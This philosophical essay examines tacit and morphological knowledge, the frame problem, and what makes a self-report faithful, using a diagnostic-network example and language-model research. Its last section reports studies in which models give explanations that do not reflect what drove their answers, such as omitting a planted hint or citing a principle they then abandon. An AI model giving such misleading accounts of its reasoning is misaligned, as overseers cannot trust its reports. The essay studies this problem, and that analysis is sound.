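In the animal network of the earlier example, a connection of −2 joins feathers and fur. If the designer cuts it, the network can no longer infer that a feathered animal has no fur, whether it is completing the pattern for a robin or a penguin. It still gets swimming right for both. That connection is the common cause of every inference from feathers to no fur, so by Davies's standard the network has tacit knowledge of the generalisation. But it has no separate knowledge of either bird, because the designer cannot remove "robins do not swim" and leave "penguins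 do not fly". Both depend on the connection between flying and swimming.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

A system can follow a rule without being able to use it for anything else. *The Cognizer's Innards* (Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, 1993) distinguishes knowledge that is merely in a system from knowledge that is available to that system. Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, had seen this difference in children's drawings. Children of about five could draw a house quickly and well. When she asked them to draw a house that doesn't exist, most changed the shape or size of some part or left something out. Children of eight or older were more likely to add parts of other things, such as wings. She concluded that the younger children had a routine for drawing houses but could not yet take it apart and reuse the parts.

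Clark and Karmiloff-Smith call the change between these stages representational redescription. Once a child can do something reliably, her mind forms a new, simpler description of the routine that other processes can use. *Beyond modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith's summary of her theory, describes this as information in a system gradually becoming explicit knowledge to the system. The first new description may still be unconscious, but later ones are available to consciousness and, finally, to speech. The old routine remains, so a child may explain correctly how she draws a house while the routine alone guides her hand.

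Knowledge that is only in the system can be morphological, provided it is also evidence and works holistically. Redescribed knowledge is explicit, so it is not morphological. Connectionist models of the time had only the first kind. In *Taking Development Seriously*, a volume in Karmiloff-Smith's honour, McClelland recalls her view that these models had left out redescription, which she thought was the more important part. The animal network, for example, uses the information that feathered animals have no fur, but it could not compare that information with a general claim about birds without something like an additional unit that stood for the generalisation.

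Carassa and Tirassa (1994), in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures*, object that the theory is about how a system uses knowledge, not how it represents it. In the clinic's alternative design, moving the base rate from the bias to an input line gave it a new form that made new uses possible. A child's brain might also give its knowledge a new form, or it might contain a usable description from the start and only later connect it to other processes. These are hard to distinguish because the child's drawings would look the same in either case.

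### Is it only a disposition?

Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, quotes Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's phrase about a mind "re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented". William Ramsey would deny that the knowledge was already represented. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that people who find information "in the weights" of a network are mistaking dispositions for representations. The weights dispose the network to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, which explains what the network does, but nothing in the network uses the weights to stand for anything. If a disposition were enough for representation, we could say that sugar contains information about water because sugar dissolves in water.

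Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a related view, which he associates with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. On this view, a set of rules such as a grammar describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws approximately describe the motion of planets, but tacit knowledge of the rules does not produce that behaviour.

Horgan and Tienson can accept much of this, since they do not claim that the weights represent anything explicitly, but they still have to explain how a network differs from sugar. The criterion used to attribute two general rules to the animal network already excludes sugar, because sugar has no contentful states to move between. Davies's requirement adds a test of which information we may attribute. If we alter the supposed source of a rule, everything that falls under the rule should change, and little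 else should.

Another answer follows from Stich's account of representation, on which a state represents that p to the extent that it resembles the belief that p in its causes, its role in inference or its other effects. Ana's background knowledge resembles a belief in all these ways, while the bias of the clinic's unit does so mainly in its effect on verdicts. On this account, no sharp line would separate dispositions from representations, and Ramsey would be right about some networks and wrong about others.

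One could also distinguish the bias from sugar by its history. Gradient descent set the bias according to how many patients in the records were ill, whereas nothing adjusted sugar to fit the facts about water. This is perhaps the most natural reply for a trained network, but Horgan and Potrč can't use it because they hold that the content is narrow.

Who is right matters a lot for self-reports. A machine that explains its diagnosis need not mention the voltage in its circuits, although the voltage helped produce the diagnosis. If the bias is only another part of the mechanism, the printed reason "I went by the test" leaves out nothing that belongs in a reason. But the base rate, unlike the voltage, would help to *justify* the diagnosis. That seems a good reason to treat the base rate as information that the explanation omits, even if Ramsey is right not to use the word "representation".

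### Davies's test applied to language models

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each thing, would fail his test. He argued that one mechanism can handle all the inputs that fall under a rule only if those inputs share a property that activates it. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs may not share such a property.

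In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that Davies's requirement is too strict. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a text. Its first layer turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding thinks this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

Her case is stronger in one respect than she makes it. The first layer of such a model normally looks up the same numbers for a word wherever it occurs, and later layers add the context, so two sentences containing "coffee" share a property at the start. But paraphrases may have no important words in common, and the model can still process similar inputs along different paths, just as two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The argument therefore depends on experiments that change the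 model.

Budding relies on 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, particularly their experiments on GPT-J, an early language model. They first disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Then they restored the activations bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to certain middle layers, and they edited the weights in one of these so that the model would place the tower in Rome.

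Such edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If GPT-J had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have affected only the sentence used to make it. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, a model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of the common cause that Davies required.

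Budding gives several reasons for caution. The edits sometimes failed to spread to paraphrases or disturbed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers. An edit might also create a new common cause strong enough to override many separate old ones, in which case we would learn little about the original model. She only infers from the better performance of newer models that they have tacit knowledge too.

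Even if Budding is right, the fact about the Eiffel Tower is probably not morphological when the model answers the question. Meng and colleagues think that the middle layers work like a look-up table, with the words "Eiffel Tower" as the key. The layers output activations that represent properties of the tower, including its location, and later layers use these to produce "Paris". On this account, the fact becomes explicit before the answer appears, much as a person recalls a name before writing it down. To find morphological content in a language model, researchers would need a fact that affects the answer without being represented by any activation along the way. Editing weights alone cannot establish that.

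Budding calls the model's knowledge tacit largely because researchers have to interpret the network to find it. But how easily researchers can find information doesn't show whether the rest of the network can use it. For example, they may easily find a bias that no other part of the network can use. In the table, "general inference" means combining a piece of information freely with the person's or system's other information.

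| Notion | Where the information sits | Can its possessor state it? | Is it open to general inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological content | Standing structure | Sometimes, once a question makes it explicit | It influences many beliefs, but must become explicit to serve as a premise |
| Polanyi's tacit knowing | Passing states or standing structure | Often not | Varies |
| Skill | Both, usually together | Rarely in full | Hardly |
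| Stich's subdoxastic states | Passing states or standing structure | No, though a question may prompt a new belief | Very little |
| Stored memory | A lasting record or lasting connections | Usually | Yes, once recalled |
| Dennett's tacit information | The system's built-in know-how | Not as it stands | Not as it stands |
| Cummins's inexplicit information | Design, stage of processing, notation or surroundings | Not as it stands | Not as it stands |
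| Evans and Davies's tacit rules | A common cause of several performances | Usually not | Not required |
| Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's knowledge in a system | A working routine | No | No |
| The same knowledge after redescription | A separate explicit representation | Only at the last stage | Increasingly |

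## The argument that background knowledge must stay implicit

Ana's belief that her neighbour is in could come from morphological content or from quick, unconscious recall. Horgan thinks there is a general reason to prefer the first explanation, which is that competent human belief formation must rely extensively on morphological content. His argument starts from the frame problem, a difficulty that early artificial intelligence researchers ran into when they tried to program machines to act.

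### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to state in logic what happens when somebody acts. But a statement that painting a block makes it red leaves open whether the block is still square, so the programmer also had to state everything that painting doesn't change. *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) gives the examples that the block keeps its shape, the neighbour's cat stays asleep and the sun goes on shining. Suppose a program deals with 100 facts and 20 actions, and each action changes two of the facts. The programmer needs 40 statements to describe what changes and another 1,960 to describe what doesn't. Running such a program also took a lot of computation. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) explains that when a program moved one block, it had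 to update every other piece of information to record that it had not changed.

Researchers more or less solved this version in the 1990s, partly by letting programs draw conclusions that later information could overturn. A program could then assume that facts stayed the same unless something indicated a change.

Philosophers had meanwhile given the name "frame problem" to a broader problem. In 1984, Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot is programmed to work out every consequence of an action before starting. It has proved that the walls won't change colour and is starting a proof about how many times the wagon's wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, blows up while still listing things to ignore,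 because establishing that something is irrelevant also takes time.

Jerry Fodor widened the problem further in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He divided the mind into modules, which draw on a restricted stock of information, and central processes, which settle what a person believes. Vision is modular, so two equal lines in a well-known illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Central processes have no such restriction. Fodor called them "isotropic", meaning that anything a person believes may bear on anything else. He also called them "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the person's whole body of beliefs.

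Suppose Ana has read that a refinery strike has left the local petrol stations empty. Her neighbour may have had to walk, so his parked car is weaker evidence that he is in. This illustrates isotropy, because hardly anyone listing what bears on a neighbour's whereabouts would include industrial disputes. To illustrate the Quinean property, suppose instead that his car is in the drive but Ana hears his voice on a live radio programme. He may have taken a taxi, the programme may not be live, or she may have mistaken the voice. The best explanation is the one that fits best with everything else she believes.

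In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that a person has far too many beliefs to search, even when she only wants to know whether clouds mean she should take an umbrella. He concluded that thinking is probably not computation, at least in general, and that what it is instead is a mystery. Fetzer (1991), in *Epistemology and Cognition*, introduces an earlier paper in which Eric Lormand compares Fodor's and Dennett's versions of the frame problem with the original and suggests that they are not crucial obstacles to artificial intelligence.

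### From the frame problem to morphological content

Where Fodor saw a mystery, Horgan, Tienson and Henderson saw support for a particular view of the mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any belief may bear on any other.
2. How well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole body of beliefs.
3. People take account of this quickly and fairly well.
4. Finding every relevant item and representing it explicitly would take too long.
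5. So much of the relevant information must act without any explicit representation of it.

A being with unlimited time could represent everything, so the "must" in the conclusion is not a logical one. Henderson and Horgan, in *The Epistemological Spectrum*, hold that which ways of forming beliefs suit humans depends on contingent facts about human capacities. The third and fourth premises state facts of this kind, and the argument depends mostly on them.

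The first two premises are plausible but weaker than they may seem. Fodor modelled how people fix beliefs on how scientists test hypotheses, which many people may work on for years. Even if anything *may* bear on a belief, it doesn't follow that everything does. Ana's belief about her neighbour may depend on only a dozen facts, and the hard part is finding them.

### Checking 138 statements

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated how impractical it is to take everything into account. His example used a truth table to test whether a modest set of beliefs is consistent. The table lists every combination of true and false for the statements involved, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Two statements need four rows, and each further statement doubles the number. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in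 the time light takes to cross a proton. Even in twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent statements.

His figures hold up. A proton is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, so light crosses it in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which is enough for 1.1 × 10⁴¹ rows. The computer could therefore finish the table for at most 136 statements, which has 8.7 × 10⁴⁰ rows. The table for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows and would take about 62 billion years. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit only to 135 statements.

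But a truth table is a very slow way to look for contradictions. If two groups of beliefs have no statement in common, a program can check each group separately, and Shanahan and Baars point out that clever methods often solve even large problems of this type in reasonable time. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, reads Cherniak as wanting to show only that people do not check their beliefs with truth tables.

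The calculation also gives Horgan only limited support. Storing beliefs in connection strengths would not make it easy to check their consistency, because no known method is fast for every set of statements. A network that settles by lowering its energy may stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one. If neither explicit nor implicit processing can do a complete check, then people don't do one, and the third premise has to mean something weaker than full consistency.

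### How much do people take into account?

People often fail to connect things they know. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, gives the example of penicillin. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered it, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory. He also describes a man who knows that flames ignite petrol but lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The man wants more light, so he thinks of the match as a light source.

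People also have trouble discounting what they know to be false. Stephens describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which people read true and false statements and then recommended a prison term. Readers who were distracted by having to search for digits were more likely than the others to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false. The more false statements people took for true, the more the prison terms they recommended reflected those statements.

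Perhaps, then, people manage with short searches and rules of thumb. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd describe simple rules for guiding a search, stopping it and choosing among the results. For example, a diner facing a huge menu can order whatever she enjoyed last time. The economist Herbert Simon had proposed that people often stop at the first option that is good enough. If people form beliefs in this way too, they can rely on a few explicit facts without finding every relevant item, and the fourth premise is true but irrelevant.

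The same reply casts doubt on other broad claims about the mind's design. *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008) argues that research on simple heuristics undermines one of the main arguments for "massive modularity", the view that the mind consists entirely of modules. The reason is that people who use less information have less need for a special arrangement to handle it.

Still, rules of thumb work well only if people know when to drop them. The diner will not order the usual fish if she has just read that the harbour is polluted. She has no rule about harbours, so something else must make the news affect her choice, and this is the original problem on a smaller scale. Stephens asks whether choosing a heuristic raises a frame problem of its own. He thinks a mind of modules and heuristics can cope but will make systematic errors, such as holding beliefs that no evidence will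 change.

The lapses and the heuristics are good evidence against a strong version of the third premise, on which people weigh everything they believe. They are not evidence against a weaker version, on which people often respond sensibly, within a second or two, to a consideration that nobody could have listed beforehand. A theory of belief has to explain this ability, even though people also have lapses such as using a match to look into a petrol tank.

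### Searching in parallel

Shanahan and Baars dispute the fourth premise. They say Fodor never explains why a large number of beliefs should be a problem, since computers can search enormous collections very fast. A program can find any item in a sorted list of a billion in about thirty comparisons by halving the range each time. Search engines search billions of web pages in a fraction of a second.

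This reply is too quick, because such a search needs a key. If Ana looked up "car", she would find the news about petrol along with thousands of other things to do with cars. Shanahan and Baars consider a related worry, that a relevant conclusion might follow from several beliefs, none of which looks relevant. They answer that people miss many such conclusions too, and the penicillin story supports this. But they accept that something must explain how people so often find what they need.

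Their explanation relies on global workspace theory, which Baars introduced in the 1980s. It describes the brain as many specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, and only broadcast information is conscious. Suppose someone sees an elephant in an inkblot. In the picture that Shanahan and Baars attribute to Fodor, a central process checks whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on. In global workspace theory, a process that responds to elephant shapes is always running, and when a suitable blot appears, it becomes active and competes for access. In a computer version, each process could rate its own relevance, and the highest rating would win.

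Shanahan and Baars find support in computer models of analogy, which Fodor considered the extreme case of drawing on information from anywhere. One model, MAC/FAC (for "many are called, few are chosen"), compares the present situation with every stored one using a quick, crude test, then examines the best candidates carefully. If each stored situation has its own matching process, the time the comparison takes depends on how complicated the situations are, not on how many there are. In an older model, ARCS, the worst-case time for one part of the work on a serial computer grows with the square of the number of stored situations, and Shanahan and Baars concede that ARCS gives them only modest support.

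Brain imaging supports a different part of workspace theory, the claim that conscious information is broadcast. In one study, words activated wide areas of the brain when people saw them consciously, but the same words activated only areas for visual words when a following image hid them from awareness. This doesn't show that the brain finds relevant information through competition among specialists.

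Even so, MAC/FAC refutes the fourth premise as stated. Explicit search takes too long if it checks items one by one, but a brain doesn't have to search that way.

Parallel search handles isotropy better than it handles the Quinean property. One process per belief can test whether that belief matters, but sometimes two beliefs matter only together, as the two facts about mould did. A person with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs of them. Using Shanahan and Baars's figure of 100 billion neurons in the brain, a separate process for each pair would require five times as many processes as neurons, and larger combinations would require more. A defender of Horgan could say that a landscape of connection strengths takes account of combinations without listing them, but this is true only of combinations that learning has built into it, and the microbiologists' networks evidently had not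 learned to connect mould with medicine.

Horgan and Tienson also face a difficulty because they accept that thoughts share parts, so that anyone who can think that Ana likes Ben can also think that Ben likes Ana. Shanahan and Baars cite Haselager and van Rappard, who argue that the frame problem arises for networks too if a network theory has to explain this structure. Horgan and Tienson answer that the landscape determines which thought comes next. This describes the kind of mechanism that might solve the problem, but someone still has to show that a landscape of realistic size leads to sensible beliefs in unforeseen situations.

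### Retrieval without awareness

Cherniak's account of memory directly opposes Horgan's. It holds that beliefs in long-term memory are dormant and can affect what a person does only after passing into short-term memory, which holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person rehearses it. These items need not be conscious. For example, a driver can steer properly while absorbed in a conversation, and Cherniak allows for several working memories, some of them unconscious. On Cherniak's account, Ana's brain briefly retrieves and uses the fact that her neighbour goes everywhere by car, without her noticing.

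The trumpet joke also seems to fit this account. A listener needs four background facts, about sleep, trumpets, walls and angry neighbours. Together with the speaker's mistake, these make five items, which is within the limit.

Horgan could reply that the list is longer than it looks, since the joke also depends on the neighbour not being deaf, the trumpet not being a toy and the two men not living a mile apart. But information that *would* have changed the listener's reaction need not have played any part in it. The programs of the 1990s could assume that everything stays the same without considering each thing in turn. A listener may likewise assume that a neighbour is ordinary until she hears otherwise, and no information about deafness need play a part in her reaction, explicitly or implicitly.

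A better reply starts from Cherniak's own account. He holds that retrieval is fast because memory is organised like a filing system, so a search covers only the likely files. The man with the match searched the wrong file. The arrangement of the files therefore carries information about which things tend to matter together, and this information directs the search without being retrieved. If the mind had to look up where to look, it would first have to look up where to find that, and so on without end. The same problem arises for the specialists in a workspace, because a process that rates its own relevance needs some basis for the rating. It could consult a further record, but eventually something must act because of how the system is built. Polanyi makes a version of this argument when he remarks that even an explicit rule needs someone who tacitly applies it.

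### Possible or unavoidable?

The clinic's diagnostic unit shows that a system can use a piece of information without representing it explicitly. Language models show that networks can draw on vast background knowledge quickly. The amount of arithmetic a typical model performs for each word depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on how many facts are relevant. But the Eiffel Tower experiments suggest that a fact stored in the weights may become explicit in the activations before the model produces its answer. Fast use of stored knowledge is therefore compatible with explicit retrieval, in a machine and presumably in a brain.

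The frame problem does show that some information must stay implicit. If a system had to represent explicitly everything that guides its search for what is relevant, the search would never begin. This matters for self-reports because a person may be able to state all the facts she relied on and still be unable to say why those facts came to mind.

It is less than Horgan claims, though, because his morphological content has to count as evidence for the belief, and information about where to look usually doesn't. The connection between strikes and parked cars is a useful lead for Ana, but it is no reason to think that her neighbour is out. The news about the petrol stations is such a reason, but the argument doesn't rule out that her brain represents it explicitly for a fraction of a second. Horgan may well be right that people rely extensively on implicit evidence, and this would explain why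 such judgements feel so effortless. To show that they *must* rely on it, he would need to know how many facts a belief like Ana's depends on and how many a brain can retrieve at once, which can't be worked out from the frame problem.

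## What makes a self-report faithful

If someone asks Ana why she thought her neighbour was at home, she might answer, "His car was there, and he drives everywhere." She could say this whether her brain had briefly retrieved the fact about his driving or had used it without representing it. Her self-report is faithful if it cites what in fact produced her belief. This definition is incomplete because "produced" has more than one sense and no report can cite everything that contributed.

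### Faithful, plausible, correct

Machine-learning researchers often start from a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that an offender will commit another crime, along with an explanation for the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because she will take it for the program's real reasoning.

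People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it unless they already know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

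A faithful report can also explain a mistake. At the clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the diagnostic unit calls every patient with a positive test "not ill", and it is wrong about roughly nine in a hundred of them. Its reason, "the disease is too rare here for one positive test to settle it", is as faithful for those nine as for the others. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across the models and datasets it covers, although unfaithfulness about the final answer tended to rise with the model's uncertainty about it.

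Sincerity is also distinct from faithfulness. Someone who confabulates believes what she says but cites factors that played no part. An insincere report can also be faithful. Suppose a critic is convinced that he panned a play for its dull script, but tells the offended playwright that he was only in a bad mood. If his mood was in fact the reason for his verdict, his report is faithful even though he meant it as a lie.

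### What "because" can mean

When Ana explains her belief that her neighbour was home by saying that he drives everywhere, she could mean that this fact made a difference to her belief, that it was her reason for the belief, or that she consciously thought about it beforehand. Some of these claims can be true when others are false.

*Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (Sandis, 2015) describes an imaginary Professor Moody, whose moods affect the grades he gives. In one mood he finds an essay's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and in another he might have found it imaginative. Moody's reason for the grade is that the reference is pedestrian, and his mood explains why this struck him as a reason. Sandis illustrates the difference between a cause and a person's reason with BSE, which may be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying. He complains that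 psychologists who discover an influence like Moody's mood often present it as the person's "real reason".

Morphological content can make a difference to a belief and serve as a reason for it, but it stays implicit while the belief forms, so the person cannot have consciously rehearsed it. If Ana had thought that her neighbour usually walked, the parked car would not have convinced her that he was in, so the fact that he usually drives made a difference. It also served as a reason, because it made the car good evidence that he was in. Her report is false only if she adds that she remembers thinking about how he gets around.

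Some philosophers would deny that a fact can be someone's reason if she was unaware of it. Boswell describes a man, "Freudian Dave", who kneels out of a repressed hope of forgiveness without knowing why. Boswell grants that the hope motivates Dave, but denies that it is a reason *of his* in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's sense. Ana's case is different because she would offer the fact about the driving as soon as anyone asked. A doctor whose judgement depends on a regularity she could never state is more like Dave.

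We can say that information served as a reason if it affected the judgement by counting as evidence for or against it. This definition covers the doctor and the diagnostic unit as well as Ana, and it excludes Moody's mood. But Moody may not be able to tell a mood from a reason that affected his judgement without his noticing. Miller warns that Horgan and Timmons's account of moral judgement could support scepticism about whether we understand our own motivating reasons.

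### When knowledge is unreportable

Ana did not think of her neighbour's habits when she saw his car, but she can state them at once if asked. Other information is harder to recover. Suppose a doctor says that a patient "just looks ill" but cannot say why. A colleague asks whether she would worry as much if the patient were talking normally, and she realises that his silence had alarmed her. Finally, a doctor may rely on a pattern in her past cases that no question would lead her to state.

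Only the regularity is properly "unreportable". Ana's knowledge was merely unrehearsed, and the doctor had not yet put the significance of the patient's silence into words. Morphological content can be any of these three kinds, because its definition concerns only the time when the belief forms.

What a system can report also depends on its means of reporting. Whether the clinic's machine can print the base rate depends on what its printing part can access, although the unit and its verdicts are the same either way. With people, we should count as reportable only what questions can draw out of them, not what they learn from a lesson. A speaker who reads a grammar book may then state a rule she has followed since childhood, but she got the statement from the book.

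A question can also suggest its own answer. The doctor may have settled on the patient's silence only because her colleague suggested it. To test this, the colleague could check whether the doctor's concern about later, otherwise similar patients varies with how much they talk.

### Testing a report by changing the facts

The colleague's check works because citing a factor commits the speaker to a prediction. If the factor helped produce the verdict, changing it should change the verdict, at least in some circumstances. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do with related inputs. For example, if a model gives different diagnoses to two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should mention age.

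*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A language model said that a function for producing random numbers would give results from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, but in only one of 30 when the inputs were called "a" and "b".

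We can apply the same test to the clinic's unit. Suppose that at the 1% clinic, the unit's machine calls a patient with a positive test "not ill" and prints one of three reasons.

| Printed reason | Change | Verdict the reason leads us to expect | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I went by the test" | Remove the test | ill | not ill (1%) |
| "The test was positive, but the disease is rare here" | Raise the base rate to 30% | ill | ill (81%) |
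| "The patient has no cough" | Give the patient a cough | ill | not ill (9%) |

Only the reason that cites both the test and the base rate passes. It also shows that the test counted against the verdict, so removing the test would not change the verdict. This reason could still be more informative. With a positive test, the verdict changes when the base rate exceeds one in eleven, so someone who knows only that the disease is "rare" could not predict the verdict at a base rate of 5% or 15%.

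Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination, though. An untested patient at the 1% clinic is judged "not ill". A positive test raises the probability of illness to 9%, and raising the base rate to 30% instead makes it 30%. Neither change alone alters the verdict, but together they raise the probability to 81% and change the verdict to "ill". A tester who tried only single changes would conclude that neither factor mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts a factor as influential only if inserting it changes the decision, which would lead to this mistake. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for varying a single concept at a time, and they let up to two features change.

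They also score explanations by how much they improve predictions. Other language models predict the first model's answers to related questions, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is one third. A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative score means it makes predictions worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this kind of predictability as a special case of faithfulness, but an explanation can help with prediction without citing a cause. Suppose the staff at the 30% clinic test only patients who cough. The machine could then print "I went by the cough", which would help an observer predict its verdicts on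 real patients even though the machine has no input for coughing. The observer would discover the error only by looking at a patient who coughs but hasn't been tested. Mayne and colleagues take their related cases from real data, which keeps them realistic, but this problem can still arise when two features change together.

Information in the standing structure is harder to test. For example, raising the base rate in the table requires resetting the unit's bias. Many tests of language models edit only the prompt, so they can't remove information that is only in the weights. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still classify a text as positive or negative after an experimenter removes all the sentiment words. They take this as a reason to distrust tests that remove words, since the model may be relying on stored knowledge instead of the text.

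Editing prompts can still reveal standing information indirectly. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave, although nothing in the prompt called for one. The model also plotted sine waves in response to other MATLAB prompts but never did so in R or JavaScript, which suggests a habit specific to MATLAB. A similar method works with people. We cannot reset Ana's connections, but we can show her other neighbours' cars and see which ones convince her that the owner is in.

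### What a report may leave out

If thousands of background items contributed to a belief, every report of its causes is partial. Jacovi and Goldberg say that any explanation approximates the real process and so loses information. They therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives a stricter rule, that a self-explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor influences the decision. This rule works when an experimenter inserts one factor and asks only about that one. It is too strict as a general standard, because every report leaves out some influences and so none would count as faithful. Citing a factor that had no influence is still always a fault.

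Omitting a factor is misleading if it would lead the listener to expect the wrong verdict in cases that matter to her question, and mentioning the factor would correct her. Ana need not say that her neighbour has only one car, since most listeners will assume something like that, but she should tell someone who thinks he has two. The clinic's machine should report the base rate, because a doctor who hears only "I went by the test" is likely to misjudge what the machine would do at another clinic.

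Whether a self-report is faithful also depends on what the listener wants explained. If she asks why a patient with a positive test has a 9% probability of illness when an untested patient at the same clinic has only 1%, "I went by the test" is a good answer, because the base rate is the same for both patients and does not explain the difference.

Mayne and colleagues describe a case that fails this standard. They asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to go straight on again. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when it leads all their predictor models to the wrong answer. However, they took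 only one answer to each question, and language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the switch might be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question, which makes chance less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers are too quick to call omissions unfaithful. In some experiments, the prompt includes a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and the model changes its answer to match but does not mention the professor in its written reasoning. They argue that this reasoning may be merely incomplete. When they sampled more answers from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to about 90%. This is good evidence that the model could mention the hint, so the omission need not mean that the hint was unreportable. But a reader usually sees only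 one answer. If it leaves out the professor, she will wrongly expect the model to answer the same way without the hint, so the omission is misleading even if everything in the written reasoning is true.

### Getting it right by inference

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their own judgements by using general theories about causes to infer what would plausibly cause such judgements, not by observing the process that produced them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the resulting reports are sometimes correct. If so, people can be right about the causes of their judgements without privileged access, which *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* (2018) describes as a distinctive way of knowing about oneself that is more reliable than the ways available to other people.

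A correct self-report is faithful even if the speaker reached it by inference, because faithfulness depends on whether the cited factors produced the judgement. Ana might infer, as a friend could, that she must have relied on her neighbour's driving habits. If she did rely on them, her report is as true as it would be if she had watched her belief form. Karvonen and colleagues likewise use "self-explanation" without implying that a model introspects. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their predictions and so are unlikely to explain those predictions by genuine introspection. This lack of access is a reason to expect errors, but a correct explanation would still be faithful.

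How a speaker found out matters when we decide whether to trust her next report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call an AI's claims about itself faithful if they are accurate, and grounded if they arise from the process they describe. They look for grounding by checking whether the same parts of a model's weights matter both for its choices and for its reports about them. They call a model that reports accurately by some unconnected route a "correct confabulator", although confabulators usually cite the wrong factors. The clinic's machine would be one if it printed the stored sentence "the disease is rare here" after every negative verdict. The sentence would name the deciding factor for each patient with a positive test at the 1% clinic, so those reports would be faithful, but they would not be grounded, because the machine would print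 the same sentence however it reached the verdict.

If the engineer resets the bias for the 30% clinic, where an untested patient also gets "not ill", the machine still prints that the disease is rare, which is now false. A machine that runs its unit on an imaginary untested patient would print 30% instead. This report is grounded, but it doesn't require privileged access, because an outsider with a copy of the unit could run it the same way.

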